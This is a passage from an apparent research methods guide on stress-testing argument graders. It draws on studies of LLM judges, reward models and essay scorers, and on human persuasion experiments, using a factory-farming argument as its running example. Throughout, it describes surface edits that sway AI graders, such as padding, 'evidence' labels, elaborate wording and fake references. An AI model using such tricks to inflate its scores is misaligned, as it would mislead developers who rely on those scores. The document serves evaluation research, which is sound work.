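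This check matters more when a language model makes the edits. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo damage answers it had written earlier. The model sometimes made the wrong kind of change, or explained the intended change correctly but didn't make it in the answer. Students therefore compared every edited answer with the original and classed the edit as valid, invalid or not deserving a lower score. The researchers kept the edits in the last group as controls.

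How much readers agree depends on what the tester asks them. In *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators compared the logic of pairs of research reports. Without criteria, their agreement was 0.37 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. General definitions of eight criteria raised it to 0.67, and questions written for each pair raised it to 0.71.

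A question written for the farming argument might be "Which version gives more reason to think that factory farming causes intense suffering?" Readers would probably agree on the answer, but the question reveals which answer the tester wants. Asking the general question about support first would be safer.

### ReportLogic

Zhao and colleagues' experiment on language models as graders is the most complete template for this procedure, though it uses research reports rather than moral arguments. The reports are long answers that language models wrote from web sources, on subjects such as the market for laboratory devices that break open cells. The question filter rejected politics and ideology, so the collection probably contains little moral argument.

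The criteria nonetheless measure something close to support. Zhao and colleagues assess whether a reader could trace, understand and verify a report's reasoning, not whether its facts are correct. Three of their eight criteria come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. One is whether the evidence is sufficient and relevant. Another is whether the report states its warrants, the steps that explain why the evidence supports a claim, as P2 does in the farming argument. The third is whether the report qualifies its conclusions and deals with counterexamples. The other five cover matters such as organisation, consistency and the connections between neighbouring passages.

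The researchers sampled 300 reports and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, edit them. One suite of edits put a defect into a report under a single criterion, for example by removing a warrant from a chain of causes. The other suite left the logic intact and changed the surface in one of five ways:

- repeating points in other words to make the report longer;
- adding headings, numbering and short summaries;
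- adding cautious phrases without any new conditions;
- labelling existing statements as "evidence";
- rewriting an existing causal claim in "because" and "therefore" form.

Two trained annotators screened every edited report before grading, and both had to agree that it passed three checks. The first was isolation: a defect had to affect only its intended criterion, and a surface edit had to affect none. The second was that the edit be minimal, leaving the rest of the report close to the original. The third was bounded strength: a defect had to be noticeable without making the report obviously incoherent, and a surface edit had to be one a real writer could plausibly make. Edits that failed were returned to Gemini or discarded.

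The published examples suggest that some edits with unintended changes still pass this screening. In one, the original report describes a new financial infrastructure as a "potential" result of blockchain-style technology and lists unsolved problems. The edited version calls the result "inevitable". This strengthens the conclusion without adding evidence, so the conclusion is less well supported, as it would be if "most buyers" became "all buyers" in the farming argument. But the edited report also adds a doubtful factual claim, that modern algorithms "consistently provide reliable outcomes" in lending and insurance. A grader might prefer the original because of the overstatement, as intended, or because of the new claim.

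### How ReportLogic counts ties

For each pair, a grader could prefer the original, prefer the edited version or call a tie. Zhao and colleagues measured failure by the attack success rate, the share of pairs in which an edit had its intended effect on the grader. They counted ties in opposite ways in the two suites.

| Grader's answer | When the edit adds a defect | When the edit changes only the surface |
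|---|---|---|
| Original is better | Attack fails | Attack fails |
| Tie | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
| Edited version is better | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |

If the edited report has a defect, the grader should score it lower, so a tie means the grader missed the defect. A tie is correct if the two reports are logically equivalent.

Comparing one suite's rate with the other's is therefore misleading. A grader that chose among the three answers at random would have an attack success rate of about 67% for defects and 33% for surface changes. A grader that called every pair a tie would have rates of 100% and 0%.

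Another weakness of the surface suite is that it also passes a grader that prefers the original. A grader that always chooses the shorter report would have a perfect record on the lengthened reports, even though length decided every answer. A tester who wants to know whether surface changes affect the score should count a preference for either version.

Zhao and colleagues' second measure for the reports with defects is the isolation rate, which is how often a grader lowered its rating on the damaged criterion without lowering the others. A low rate suggests a halo effect, in which one overall impression moves the scores on every criterion together. If a grader gave the farming argument lower marks for clarity and tone, as well as for sufficiency, after the repaired deletion of P1, that would reduce its isolation rate.

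### Which edits the graders missed

DeepSeek-V3 was the worst grader at detecting defects, with high attack success rates on nearly every criterion. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max did much better.

OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, often missed defects in warrants and in the connections between neighbouring passages. Yet it had the highest isolation rate on most criteria, so when it did notice a defect, it usually attributed it correctly. Zhao and colleagues suspect the misses came from gap repair, in which a grader silently supplies a premise that the text lacks, but they didn't test this.

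The seriousness of o3's failure is debatable, because a missing warrant is like a missing P2, which many human readers would also supply. But the ReportLogic criterion is whether the report makes its warrants explicit, and a grader who fills them in is not applying that criterion.

Qwen3-Max had roughly the opposite profile. It was good at preferring the undamaged report but had the lowest isolation rate overall, which suggests that one defect led it to lower its other ratings too. It would satisfy a tester who looked only at the overall score, but its ratings would be less useful than o3's for finding out what was wrong with the report.

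Of the surface changes, added length swayed the graders most consistently. Extra structure and the "evidence" labels had some effect, and cautious wording had the least.

Zhao and colleagues trained their own grader, LogicJudge, partly to resist such changes. They trained it on comparisons where o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all agreed, regardless of which report came first. On unedited pairs, it matched the human preference 73% to 75% of the time, more often than any of the other graders, and it was relatively robust to most of the edits. However, length still influenced its judgments, and it often missed weak connections between neighbouring passages. The researchers think it missed them because such defects are spread over several sentences, while the training data contained only brief, general explanations. LogicJudge may also have learned this weakness from o3, which had trouble with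 the same defect.

After each edit, a language model compared the two reports and wrote questions for all of these graders, with hints about where in the text to look. Those questions may have drawn the graders' attention to the defect. A grader given only a general instruction to assess the logic might miss more defects.

The attack success rates also depend on how subtle the edits were, which the screeners controlled. Two graders tested on the same edits can be compared fairly, but there is no reason to expect the same rates from a grader given a five-sentence moral argument. All the graders named here also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones now exist.

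### Removing the question from a mathematics solution

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tried a cruder deletion on reward models, which score answers so that a developer can train another model on the scores or pick the best of several answers. Xu and colleagues removed the question from mathematics problems and gave the reward model only the solution.

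In the main experiment, one language model wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose the one it scored highest. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, averaged over four sets of problems. The Llama reward model chose from eight solutions by a weaker model, so its results are lower throughout.

| What the reward model saw | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | Llama 8B, best of 8 |
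|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 |
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 |

For the smallest reward model, removing the question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but that was about a fifth of the 2.1 points gained by using a reward model at all. The Llama model lost 3 points of a 10.4-point gain, or nearly 30%. Xu and colleagues call the effect of removing the question minor, which is fair for total accuracy but less so for the reward model's contribution.

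In a separate test, they replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. This changed the smallest model's rewards more than removing the question did, especially on a set of grade-school problems. They measured only the change in reward here, so it isn't clear how much the altered numbers would have affected the choice of solutions.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend more on whether the text is consistent than on whether the solution follows from the question. A more charitable reading is that the scores are reasonable, because a mathematics solution usually repeats the numbers it uses, and a reader can often reconstruct most of the question from it. Deleting the question is then like deleting P1 when P5 makes nearly the same claim, so the score should barely change. Altered numbers contradict the solution, which a careful grader should penalize.

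Either way, the experiment shows why a tester should treat deleting a premise and contradicting it as different edits. A grader that only checks for inconsistency would probably lower the score if P1 became "Factory farming causes animals very little suffering", because P1 would then contradict the rest of the argument. It might not lower the score if P1 were simply deleted, because the remaining argument would still be consistent. A tester who only tried the contradiction would overestimate how well the grader tracked support.

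These reward models were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the experiment is from early 2025. A later paper, *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025), didn't repeat the experiment but tested a reward model with 27 billion parameters on solutions that either did or didn't acknowledge using the answers in a mathematics book. When the prompt forbade using those answers, the acknowledgement affected the reward. Without that instruction, correct solutions got high rewards with or without an acknowledgement. So at least one part of the prompt did affect that model's rewards.

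*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a type of reward model that Xu and colleagues did not test, which compares two answers in writing before choosing between them. Written reasoning might help a grader notice that the question is missing, but o3's trouble with missing warrants is a reason not to assume so.

### Earlier experiments with damaged answers

The 2024 experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest because it tested older models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. It used 2,400 edited answers to general questions, including 516 controls. One of the 22 categories of edit removed a fact essential to a correct and complete answer, much like deleting the essential premise P1. On average, the five graders missed more than half of the damaging edits.

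When GPT-4-Turbo scored factual answers with a simple prompt and an explanation, its score stayed the same for 54% of the damaged answers. Adding a detailed rubric raised this to 73%. However, scores also changed for 29% of the harmless control edits with the simple prompt, compared with 4% with the rubric, so the simple prompt had looked more sensitive partly because its scores changed more often for any reason. The rubric also had only three possible scores, so a small loss of quality might not have been enough to lower an answer's score. Using five possible scores helped slightly.

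The results for Llama-3-70B show even more clearly why control edits are needed. When given a correct answer for comparison, the model almost never gave a damaged answer full marks, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless paraphrases. Without the paraphrases, its harsh marking would have looked like nearly perfect detection.

Doddapaneni and colleagues also found cases in which a grader's written explanation mentioned the error but the score didn't change. A tester who reads only the explanations could wrongly conclude that the grader had passed.

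Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) came closer to moral argument in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* They staged debates about 200 claims, including that it should be illegal to declaw a cat. One model tried to persuade another, using either its own arguments or versions that a helper model had rewritten to include fallacies. GPT-3.5 ended up agreeing with 29% of the claims after ordinary arguments and 37% after fallacious ones. GPT-4's agreement rose from 37% to 67%.

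According to the paper's abstract, fallacies convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often and GPT-4 69% more often. Those figures don't follow from the rates, which give increases of about 28% and 81%.

Payandeh and colleagues included a sensible control, a third set of debates in which the helper gave logical advice, to test whether simply having a helper explained the difference. On average, GPT-4 accepted 28% of the claims with the fallacious helper but not with the logical one. The reverse happened for under 1% of claims.

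Even so, this was a poor test of whether the models could recognise support. The instructions to the helper listed false information as a type of fallacy. If someone supports C with an invented study of animal suffering, the premise is false, but a reader who accepts it may have an excellent reason to accept C. The helper could also change the length and tone of each argument. The experiment showed that these two models were easy to mislead in a debate, but it didn't measure how they would score an argument. By 2026, Zhao and colleagues were making much narrower edits and having people screen them.

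### Do people notice missing support?

Persuasion researchers have compared more and less complete versions of the same message for decades. *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect* (O'Keefe, 1998) combined the results of these experiments in a meta-analysis to estimate an average effect. Some of the studies varied whether a message spelled out its premises and supporting information, and others varied whether it named its sources.

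*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that messages with more complete arguments were more persuasive, with an average correlation of about 0.14 over 18 studies. If half of all readers were persuaded overall, that would mean roughly 57% of those who read the fuller version and 43% of the others. Naming sources had a smaller effect, about 0.07 over 13 studies. One of the experiments on completeness varied whether advertisements stated the warrants for their claims, which closely resembles deleting P2.

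This is encouraging, but the readers in these studies were not grading arguments, and whether a message persuades someone can differ from how well argued they think it is. Spelling out premises also tends to make a message longer. O'Keefe suggests that explicit premises may work partly by making readers trust the advocate more. He also considers whether leaving premises out could persuade more, because readers have to supply them and so become involved in the argument.

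The effect is also unreliable for any single message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed meta-analyses of many ways to vary a message. The typical average effect was a correlation of only about 0.10, and the likely range for a new message included effects in the opposite direction. So a tester who deletes P1 from one argument and finds no change among human readers has learned very little, and needs to try the edit on many arguments.

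People seem to notice weaknesses in an argument more often when they read it closely. In persuasion experiments, strong arguments are generally more persuasive than weak ones, and the 2002 review reports that the difference grows when people think harder about the message, for instance because the topic affects them personally. Someone paid a few cents to rate fifty arguments on a subject they don't care about may miss a deletion they would notice in an argument about their own job.

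## Adding irrelevant or weak reasons

A grader that only counted reasons would pass most deletion tests. Deleting P1 from the farming argument, for example, would cut the count from four to three and correctly lower the score. But the grader would also raise the score if the argument mentioned that supermarkets have redesigned their meat counters. To catch this error, the tester has to add a reason that gives little or no support and check that the score doesn't go up.

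The score might go down instead. Whether that is a mistake depends on what question the grader was answering.

### Four sentences to add

Each sentence below could go into the farming paragraph just before the conclusion.

| Addition | Example | Effect on support | What the overall score should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true but irrelevant fact | "Many supermarkets have redesigned their meat counters" | None | Stay the same or fall slightly |
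| A weak but relevant reason | "Some factory farms smell bad enough to annoy their neighbours" | A very small rise | Stay about the same |
| A restatement of P1 | "In other words, factory farming makes animals suffer badly for a long time" | None | Stay the same or fall slightly |
| A decorative authority | "Many distinguished experts have written about factory farming" | None | Stay the same or fall slightly |

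The smell bothers other people, so it counts a little in favour of C. If its likelihood ratio is 1.05, another invented number, the undecided reader's odds go from 6 to 6.3 and the probability of C rises from 0.857 to 0.863. That rise is too small to show on a ten-point scale, so the tester can't fail a grader for leaving the score unchanged, but an increase of a whole point would be suspicious.

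A restatement must not add a new claim. "Animals on factory farms are in agony from birth" is stronger than P1, so a grader could reasonably give the argument more credit for it. Repeating a premise can also help when the original wording is hard to follow, but P1 is clear enough.

The decorative sentence mentions experts without saying what they concluded, so even a reader who trusts them completely has no more reason to accept any of the premises. A sentence such as "Most veterinary scientists agree that factory farming causes intense suffering", however, could rightly raise the acceptability score. An invented citation for P1 is also a poor test, because a grader that can't look it up may sensibly give it some weight. The tester would then learn how much weight the grader gives citations, but not much about support.

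Adding a good reason of the same length gives a useful comparison. For example, "Factory farming injures many of its workers" has seven words, like the sentence about meat counters. A grader that tracks support should score the argument higher with the sentence about injuries than with the one about meat counters. If both additions raise the score by the same amount, the grader is probably rewarding length or the number of reasons.

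### When an irrelevant sentence should cost marks

A teacher marking the farming paragraph could take off a mark for the irrelevant sentence about meat counters, because it wastes the reader's time and suggests that the writer can't tell what counts as a reason. But P1 to P4 still give as much reason to accept C as before, because all four premises are still there and the new sentence doesn't contradict them.

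An overall score can't distinguish the two responses, so if it falls from 8 to 7, the tester should ask about support separately: "If all the premises are true, how much reason do they give to accept the conclusion?" The answer should be the same with and without the added reason about meat counters.

The wording of the added sentence also matters. Few graders would object to the paragraph's opening sentence, "People have argued about meat for centuries", because nobody would take it for a premise. "Furthermore, many supermarkets have redesigned their meat counters" looks like an attempt at a reason, especially if the next sentence begins with "So", and graders could fairly mark it down more for relevance. The tester should decide beforehand whether the added sentence is meant as background or as a bad reason.

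### Empty reasons at the copying machine

The best-known evidence that people accept empty reasons comes from an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). It studied 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked to go first, sometimes giving a reason. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

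| Reason for the request | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

In a study by Langer and colleagues, some people asking to use a copying machine gave the reason that they had to make copies. That adds nothing to the request, because everyone who wants to use the machine has to make copies. It is a little like arguing that people ought not to buy factory-farmed meat because they ought not to buy it. For small favours, the empty reason seemed to work as well as a real one. For large favours it made no difference, and the researchers concluded that people start paying attention to the reason when agreeing would take some effort.

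Only 15 or 16 people heard each version of the request for a small favour. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman combined the small and large favours and found that 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The empty reason added 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error (how much such an estimate typically varies by chance) of 11 points. For small favours alone it added 33 points, with a standard error of 14, but Gelman points out that anyone looking through several comparisons in noisy data is likely to find one that seems impressive. The theory is about the difference between the effects on small and large favours, which was also 33 points, with a standard error of 19.

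The attempts at replication don't help much. Folkes reported four studies in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). In one, people were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two others, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the 1978 results, but Folkes had changed the conditions and the wording, so these were not exact replications. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This is a much weaker claim than the popular one that the word "because" is almost enough by itself to make people comply.

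A tester who expects human graders to reward any sentence containing "because" is therefore relying mainly on evidence from 46 people who were asked to do a small favour, not to grade anything.

### Why more can be worse

Other experiments suggest that extra material can weaken a case. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) described a "dilution effect", in which useless information makes people respond less strongly to useful information. People who read relevant facts about someone made less extreme predictions about that person when they also read trivial details.

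Dilution pulls a judgement towards the middle, so it should lower the score of a strong argument but might raise the score of a very weak one. A tester who adds irrelevant reasons only to strong arguments would miss the second effect.

The effect may be reasonable. *Discerning What Matters* notes that readers of a short moral scenario ordinarily expect whatever it mentions to matter. A reader who expects the same of the farming argument may wonder what the new meat counters have to do with C. They might guess that the shops are hiding something, or that they have started to sell better meat. The added sentence would then change the argument the reader has in mind, even though the tester chose it because it had no bearing on the conclusion.

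Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011) found that even evidence supporting an outcome can make people think it less likely. People who read about a weak cause of some outcome, such as a small tax credit intended to encourage electric cars, thought the outcome less likely than people who read about no cause. Yet people who assessed the same evidence separately thought it supported the outcome.

Hahn's account of faint praise could explain this if readers took the weak cause to mean there was no stronger one. Fernbach and colleagues ran another experiment to rule that out, and preferred the explanation that people focus on the weak cause and forget other causes they might have thought of. If they are right, this may be less of a problem for written arguments. The smell of factory farms might distract a reader from the animals' suffering, but P1 is still on the page as a reminder.

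Petty and Cacioppo (1984) found that the effect of extra arguments depended on how much the issue mattered to the reader. Students read either three or nine arguments for a new university examination, and the arguments were either all strong or all weak. The number of arguments made more difference to students whom the examination wouldn't affect, while the quality made more difference to those who might have to take it. An uninterested reader can take a long list of arguments as a rough sign that the proposal has merit.

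These results are easier to reconcile if different readers take different short cuts. Suppose that a grader would rate P1, P2 and P3 at 8 out of 10 each, P4 at 6, the smell at 2 and the meat counters at 0. (A list of separate ratings is a poor model of linked premises, as the problems with additive weights showed, but a careless grader might use one anyway.)

| Text | Number of reasons | Average rating |
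|---|---|---|
| P1 to P4 | 4 | 7.5 |
| P1 to P4 and the smell | 5 | 6.4 |
| P1 to P4 and the meat counters | 5 | 6.0 |
| P1 to P3 only | 3 | 8.0 |

A grader that counts reasons will raise its score after either addition, and a grader that averages them will lower it. The last row suggests a way to recognise averaging, because deleting P4 raises the average even though P4 supports C. So if adding the smell lowers the score, the tester should also try deleting P4. If the deletion raises the score, the grader is probably averaging. If it lowers the score, the earlier drop may just be a response to the sentence about the smell.

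It is hard to predict which shortcut a particular grader will take, but adding an irrelevant fact, a restatement or an authority cited only for show should not change the support score, so a clear change in either direction is a failure. A weak reason can justify a small rise, so only a clear fall or a large rise is a failure. The tester should look at individual changes as well as their average, since some scores may rise while others fall.

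### Padding in student essays

Automatic essay scoring has given people a practical reason to test how padding affects scores. The writing teacher Les Perelman developed BABEL, a program that turns three keywords into an essay of formal-sounding nonsense. According to *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020), Perelman showed in 2014 that the software used to grade essays for the GRE, a graduate school admission test, consistently gave these essays 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 6.

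Kabra and colleagues, in a paper first titled *Calling Out Bluff*, tested five later scoring programs with BABEL. One BABEL essay cites "professor of theory of knowledge Oscar Wilde", and a scorer built on BERT, an early language model from Google, gave the BABEL essays for the same task 53 out of 60. Three of the five programs gave the nonsense essays at least 60% of the available marks on nearly every task, while the other two gave them less than 60% on every task.

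Kabra and colleagues tested what a scorer does when padding surrounds a real argument, which nonsense essays can't show because they contain no support. They altered 2,600 essays by high-school students, adding song lyrics, excerpts from speeches, lines from Wikipedia, well-known facts, falsehoods or sentences repeated from the essay itself. In other tests, they deleted, shuffled or reworded sentences.

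The programs failed in different ways. Averaged over all the tests, EASE, an open-source scorer, gave 82% of the altered essays higher scores than the originals. A program called Memory-Nets raised about half the scores and lowered the other half by a similar amount. Its average change could therefore be near zero, and a tester who looked only at that average might think the edits had not affected its scores.

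Kabra and colleagues considered a third program, LSTM-MoT, the best of the five because it raised the scores of only 8.6% of the essays with additions. But it also raised the scores of only 8.5% of those with deletions, and when it lowered scores, the average drop was about 27% after additions and 26% after deletions. All the alterations were supposed to make the essays worse, so a program that marked down any departure from normal student writing would have done just as well. Without harmless control edits, there is no way to tell whether LSTM-MoT was doing this.

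Relevant and irrelevant additions had similar effects on the scores. This similarity is more damaging than a rise after an irrelevant addition, because it suggests that the programs weren't checking relevance at all. Length had some influence. When additions at the start made the essays longer, about 12% more of the scores rose than when the researchers kept the essays at their original length. For additions at the end, the difference was about 7%.

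The researchers also asked 200 people to score some of the altered essays. People reacted very differently from most of the programs.

| Addition to the essay | People who lowered the score | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | 91.8% | 32.8% |
| True but unrelated facts | 88.6% | 29.2% |
| False statements | 79.9% | 23.9% |
| Repeated sentences | 71.6% | 15.6% |

(The results for adding relevant lines from Wikipedia are identical, to the decimal, to those for deleting random sentences, so one set is probably a copying error.)

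People most often gave irrelevance, poor organisation or poor readability as reasons for lowering the score. Those seem like fair reasons for essays in general. Repetition lowered scores the least, and some of the few people who raised the score for it said it made the essay clearer. Strangely, adding false statements lowered scores less than adding true ones, though Kabra and colleagues had expected at least the programs to lower scores more for false statements.

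The survey probably overestimates how well people notice padding, because everyone had the original essay for comparison and some also saw its score before marking the altered version. A teacher marking unfamiliar essays has neither. The survey also had no question about support, so it can't show whether anyone thought an irrelevant fact had weakened the reasons already in the essay. Only two of the eight essay tasks asked for an argument.

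A follow-up, *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), concluded that automated essay scorers treat a text as a "bag of words", a collection in which order doesn't matter. That would explain why an irrelevant sentence does little to lower the score, since it adds more words to the collection.

In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) found that a BERT scorer's marks depended on the order of words within sentences but hardly at all on the order of the sentences. They tested it on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for speakers of other languages, which it marked on a scale from 1 to 5. Swapping words around in half of the sentences lowered the marks by 1.26 on average, but shuffling all the sentences in an essay lowered them by only 0.01. Adding a well-formed but irrelevant sentence would therefore probably not lower the marks much.

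Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the essays in more elaborate English while keeping most of the meaning. In one school essay, it changed "open my own personal store" to "inaugurate my own boutique". The table shows the average score changes for the TOEFL essays.

| Scorer | More elaborate English | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | +0.42 | −0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.27 | −0.42 |
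| GPT-4 | +0.66 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1.19 | −0.19 |

The rises in score are appropriate for an English test, which should reward a wide vocabulary, but they would be errors if the model were meant to score support. Meta's Llama 3 added six times as many marks for elaborate English as it deducted for shuffled sentences. The BERT scorer agreed with human markers more closely than these larger language models did without extra training, even though shuffling the sentences barely changed its scores.

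Wang and colleagues didn't test irrelevant additions, because they could change an essay's language without changing its content, but not the other way round. Adding a sentence to the farming argument raises the same problem on a smaller scale. "Numerous retail establishments have reconfigured their refrigerated displays" is no more relevant than the version about meat counters, but it might raise the score through its vocabulary. The added sentence should match the style of the paragraph around it.

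### References and decoration

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, had people and language models grade the same altered answers. Some alterations added invented references or decorative formatting, and both kinds of grader were vulnerable to varying degrees. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) credits this study and another with adding authority bias, "beauty" bias and the overlooking of fallacies to the known faults of model graders. It also lists preferences for longer answers and for those with a particular emotional tone.

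The models in that experiment are now several generations old, so its results are weak evidence about current graders. Its design is still useful because it tests both models and people. If a fake reference sways only the models, the tester has found a weakness of the models. If it sways people too, a model may have learned the bias from human ratings, and comparing its scores with human scores would not reveal the problem.

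For more recent models, the closest evidence is the ReportLogic experiment with added length and "evidence" labels, but only models did the grading there.

### Irrelevant detail in moral judgements

Two experiments have studied irrelevant detail in moral cases. Both test a model's own moral judgement rather than how it scores someone else's argument, so neither tests whether scores track support.

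*Discerning What Matters* compared how well six language models and people pick out the morally important features of a situation. One experiment used 12 scenarios from published research, which mostly contained only details that mattered. Another used 12 new scenarios, written for the study, that hid the important features among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. In each experiment, nearly 600 people compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

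Four models' answers identified what mattered better than the human answers did on the published scenarios, and none did worse. On the new scenarios, three did worse and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer would win an estimated 53% of comparisons with a person's answer on the published scenarios, but only 41% on the new ones.

*Discerning What Matters* takes this as a sign that earlier tests had done the hardest part of the task for the models. That may be right, but the new scenarios differed from the published ones in more than irrelevant detail. The models could have seen the published scenarios in training, and the new ones lacked the loaded words that might have served as clues. The researchers also compared the best of several human answers to each scenario with each model's first answer, which put the models at a disadvantage. All six models date from early 2025 or earlier.

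The judges rated professional philosophers no higher than other people on any part of the task. Either philosophers are no better at it than anyone else, or the judges couldn't recognise that they were better. The second possibility matters to anyone whose test relies on ordinary readers to say what is relevant in an argument.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant stories in front of moral questions. The stories were pleasant (a picnic), neutral (someone getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). In one test, the models chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run.

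Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed common moral rules. The effect was largest in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, whose average probability of choosing that action fell by more than 30 percentage points in the clear-cut cases. That probability also fell after pleasant and neutral stories. In those cases, the largest gap that Shaw and colleagues report between unpleasant and neutral stories for any model was a little over 10 points. Much of Llama's fall therefore seems to have come from adding a story of any kind.

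The stories were also much longer than some of the questions. In a test on everyday behaviour, stories averaged 941 characters and situations 57. Unpleasant stories made Qwen3 4B, from Alibaba, over 20 points more likely to call an action wrong. With personal dilemmas averaging 2,158 characters, the effects were less consistent, and the largest reported rise in verdicts that everyone involved had behaved badly was about 7 points. In both tests, the effects on GPT-4.1, the only large model in the experiment, weren't statistically significant.

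One seven-word sentence in a paragraph about farming is a much milder distraction, but the neutral stories are still worth copying. The tester could add "The meat counter smelled of fresh herbs" to one copy of the argument, "The meat counter stood near the entrance" to a second and "The meat counter smelled of rotten fish" to a third. If only the sentence about rotten fish changes the score for support, the grader is probably reacting to how unpleasant it is. If all three sentences change the score by the same amount, tone is unlikely to be the cause, and the tester should look at length and irrelevance instead.

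## Reversing the conclusion

The deletions and additions described so far all leave the conclusion, C, unchanged. A grader's opinion of factory-farmed meat could be raising or lowering every score, and comparing two versions with the same conclusion might never reveal it. To detect this effect, the tester has to change the conclusion.

There are two ways to reverse the conclusion. Both are easily called "flipping the stance", but a tester who confuses them will count correct scores as failures. A conclusion swap keeps P1 to P4 and replaces C with its opposite, so the score should fall sharply. A stance pair compares the farming argument with an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion, so the two scores should be about equal.

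### Swapping the conclusion

Choosing the opposite of C takes some care. "Most buyers ought to buy factory-farmed meat" means that they have a duty to buy it, which almost nobody believes, so a grader could mark the argument down as absurd without looking at the premises. "Most buyers do nothing wrong in buying factory-farmed meat" is fairer because many sensible people believe it.

A grader could still pass by reacting to a single word. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a task in which a model read a claim and a reason, then chose which of two warrants connected them. BERT got up to 77% right, about three points below untrained people, but words such as "not" in a warrant indicated which one was correct. Niven and Kao added a copy of each problem with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that these words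 no longer helped. BERT's accuracy fell to about chance.

BERT is long out of date, but the precaution still makes sense. The tester can write each conclusion both with and without "not".

| Conclusion | With "not" | Without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the premises | "Most buyers ought not to buy factory-farmed meat" | "Most buyers ought to avoid factory-farmed meat" |
| Opposed by the premises | "Most buyers do not act wrongly in buying factory-farmed meat" | "Most buyers are free to buy factory-farmed meat" |

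Both conclusions in the top row should get high scores for support and both in the bottom row should get low ones.

The scorer's opinion is harder to rule out as a cause of a lower score. If a vegetarian gives the original argument 9 and the reversed version 2, that might be because the premises no longer support the conclusion, or because the vegetarian disagrees with the new conclusion. To tell these apart, the tester also needs an argument whose original conclusion the vegetarian disagrees with.

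### Writing a matched opponent

Here is an attempt at one, with the same structure as the farming argument:

- Q1. Factory farming gives people cheap, nutritious food.
- Q2. It is permissible to pay for practices that give people such food when one's own purchase adds little harm.
- Q3. Most buyers' own purchases add little harm.
- Q4. Factory farming provides jobs in poor rural areas.
- Therefore, most buyers do nothing wrong in buying factory-farmed meat.

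The two argument maps have the same structure, with three linked premises and one convergent premise, but the arguments aren't equally strong. One serious harm can be enough to make a purchase wrong, so P4 gives C some support by itself. Even if a purchase supports rural jobs, it is permissible only if nothing else makes it wrong, so Q4 supports its conclusion less than P4 supports C. People also disagree about Q3, which depends on whether one shopper's choice affects how many animals farmers raise. A grader may therefore have good reasons to prefer the original argument.

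If only P1 were changed, to "Factory farming causes animals little suffering", the reverse of C wouldn't follow. P2 gives one condition that makes a purchase wrong, but doesn't rule out others. Concluding that the purchase is fine would be denying the antecedent, the same mistake as arguing that cats aren't animals because all dogs are animals and cats aren't dogs.

A tester can reverse a conclusion without weakening its support by using a principle that works in both directions: "Buying a product is wrong if, and only if, it pays for intense suffering in return for a minor gain." In one argument, the second premise is that most purchases of factory-farmed meat do this, and the conclusion is that most are wrong. In the other, the second premise is that most do not, and the conclusion is that most are not wrong. Each conclusion follows from its premises, so a grader scoring support should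 give both arguments the same score.

This pair is well matched but rather artificial. Few people would accept the "only if" part, since buying stolen goods is also wrong. The two factual premises aren't equally believable, so the tester still has to ask how much support the premises would give *if they were true*. To use more natural arguments, the tester could first have people with opposing views on meat compare the support in each pair, then keep only the pairs that both groups consider about equal.

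### Combining the two tests

The tester can swap the conclusions of a matched pair of arguments, which gives four texts in total. The scores below are invented for two graders. One tracks support but slightly favors C, and the other scores only agreement with the conclusion.

| Premises | Conclusion | Mostly tracks support | Scores only agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against buying | C | 9 | 8 |
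| Against buying | Opposite of C | 2 | 3 |
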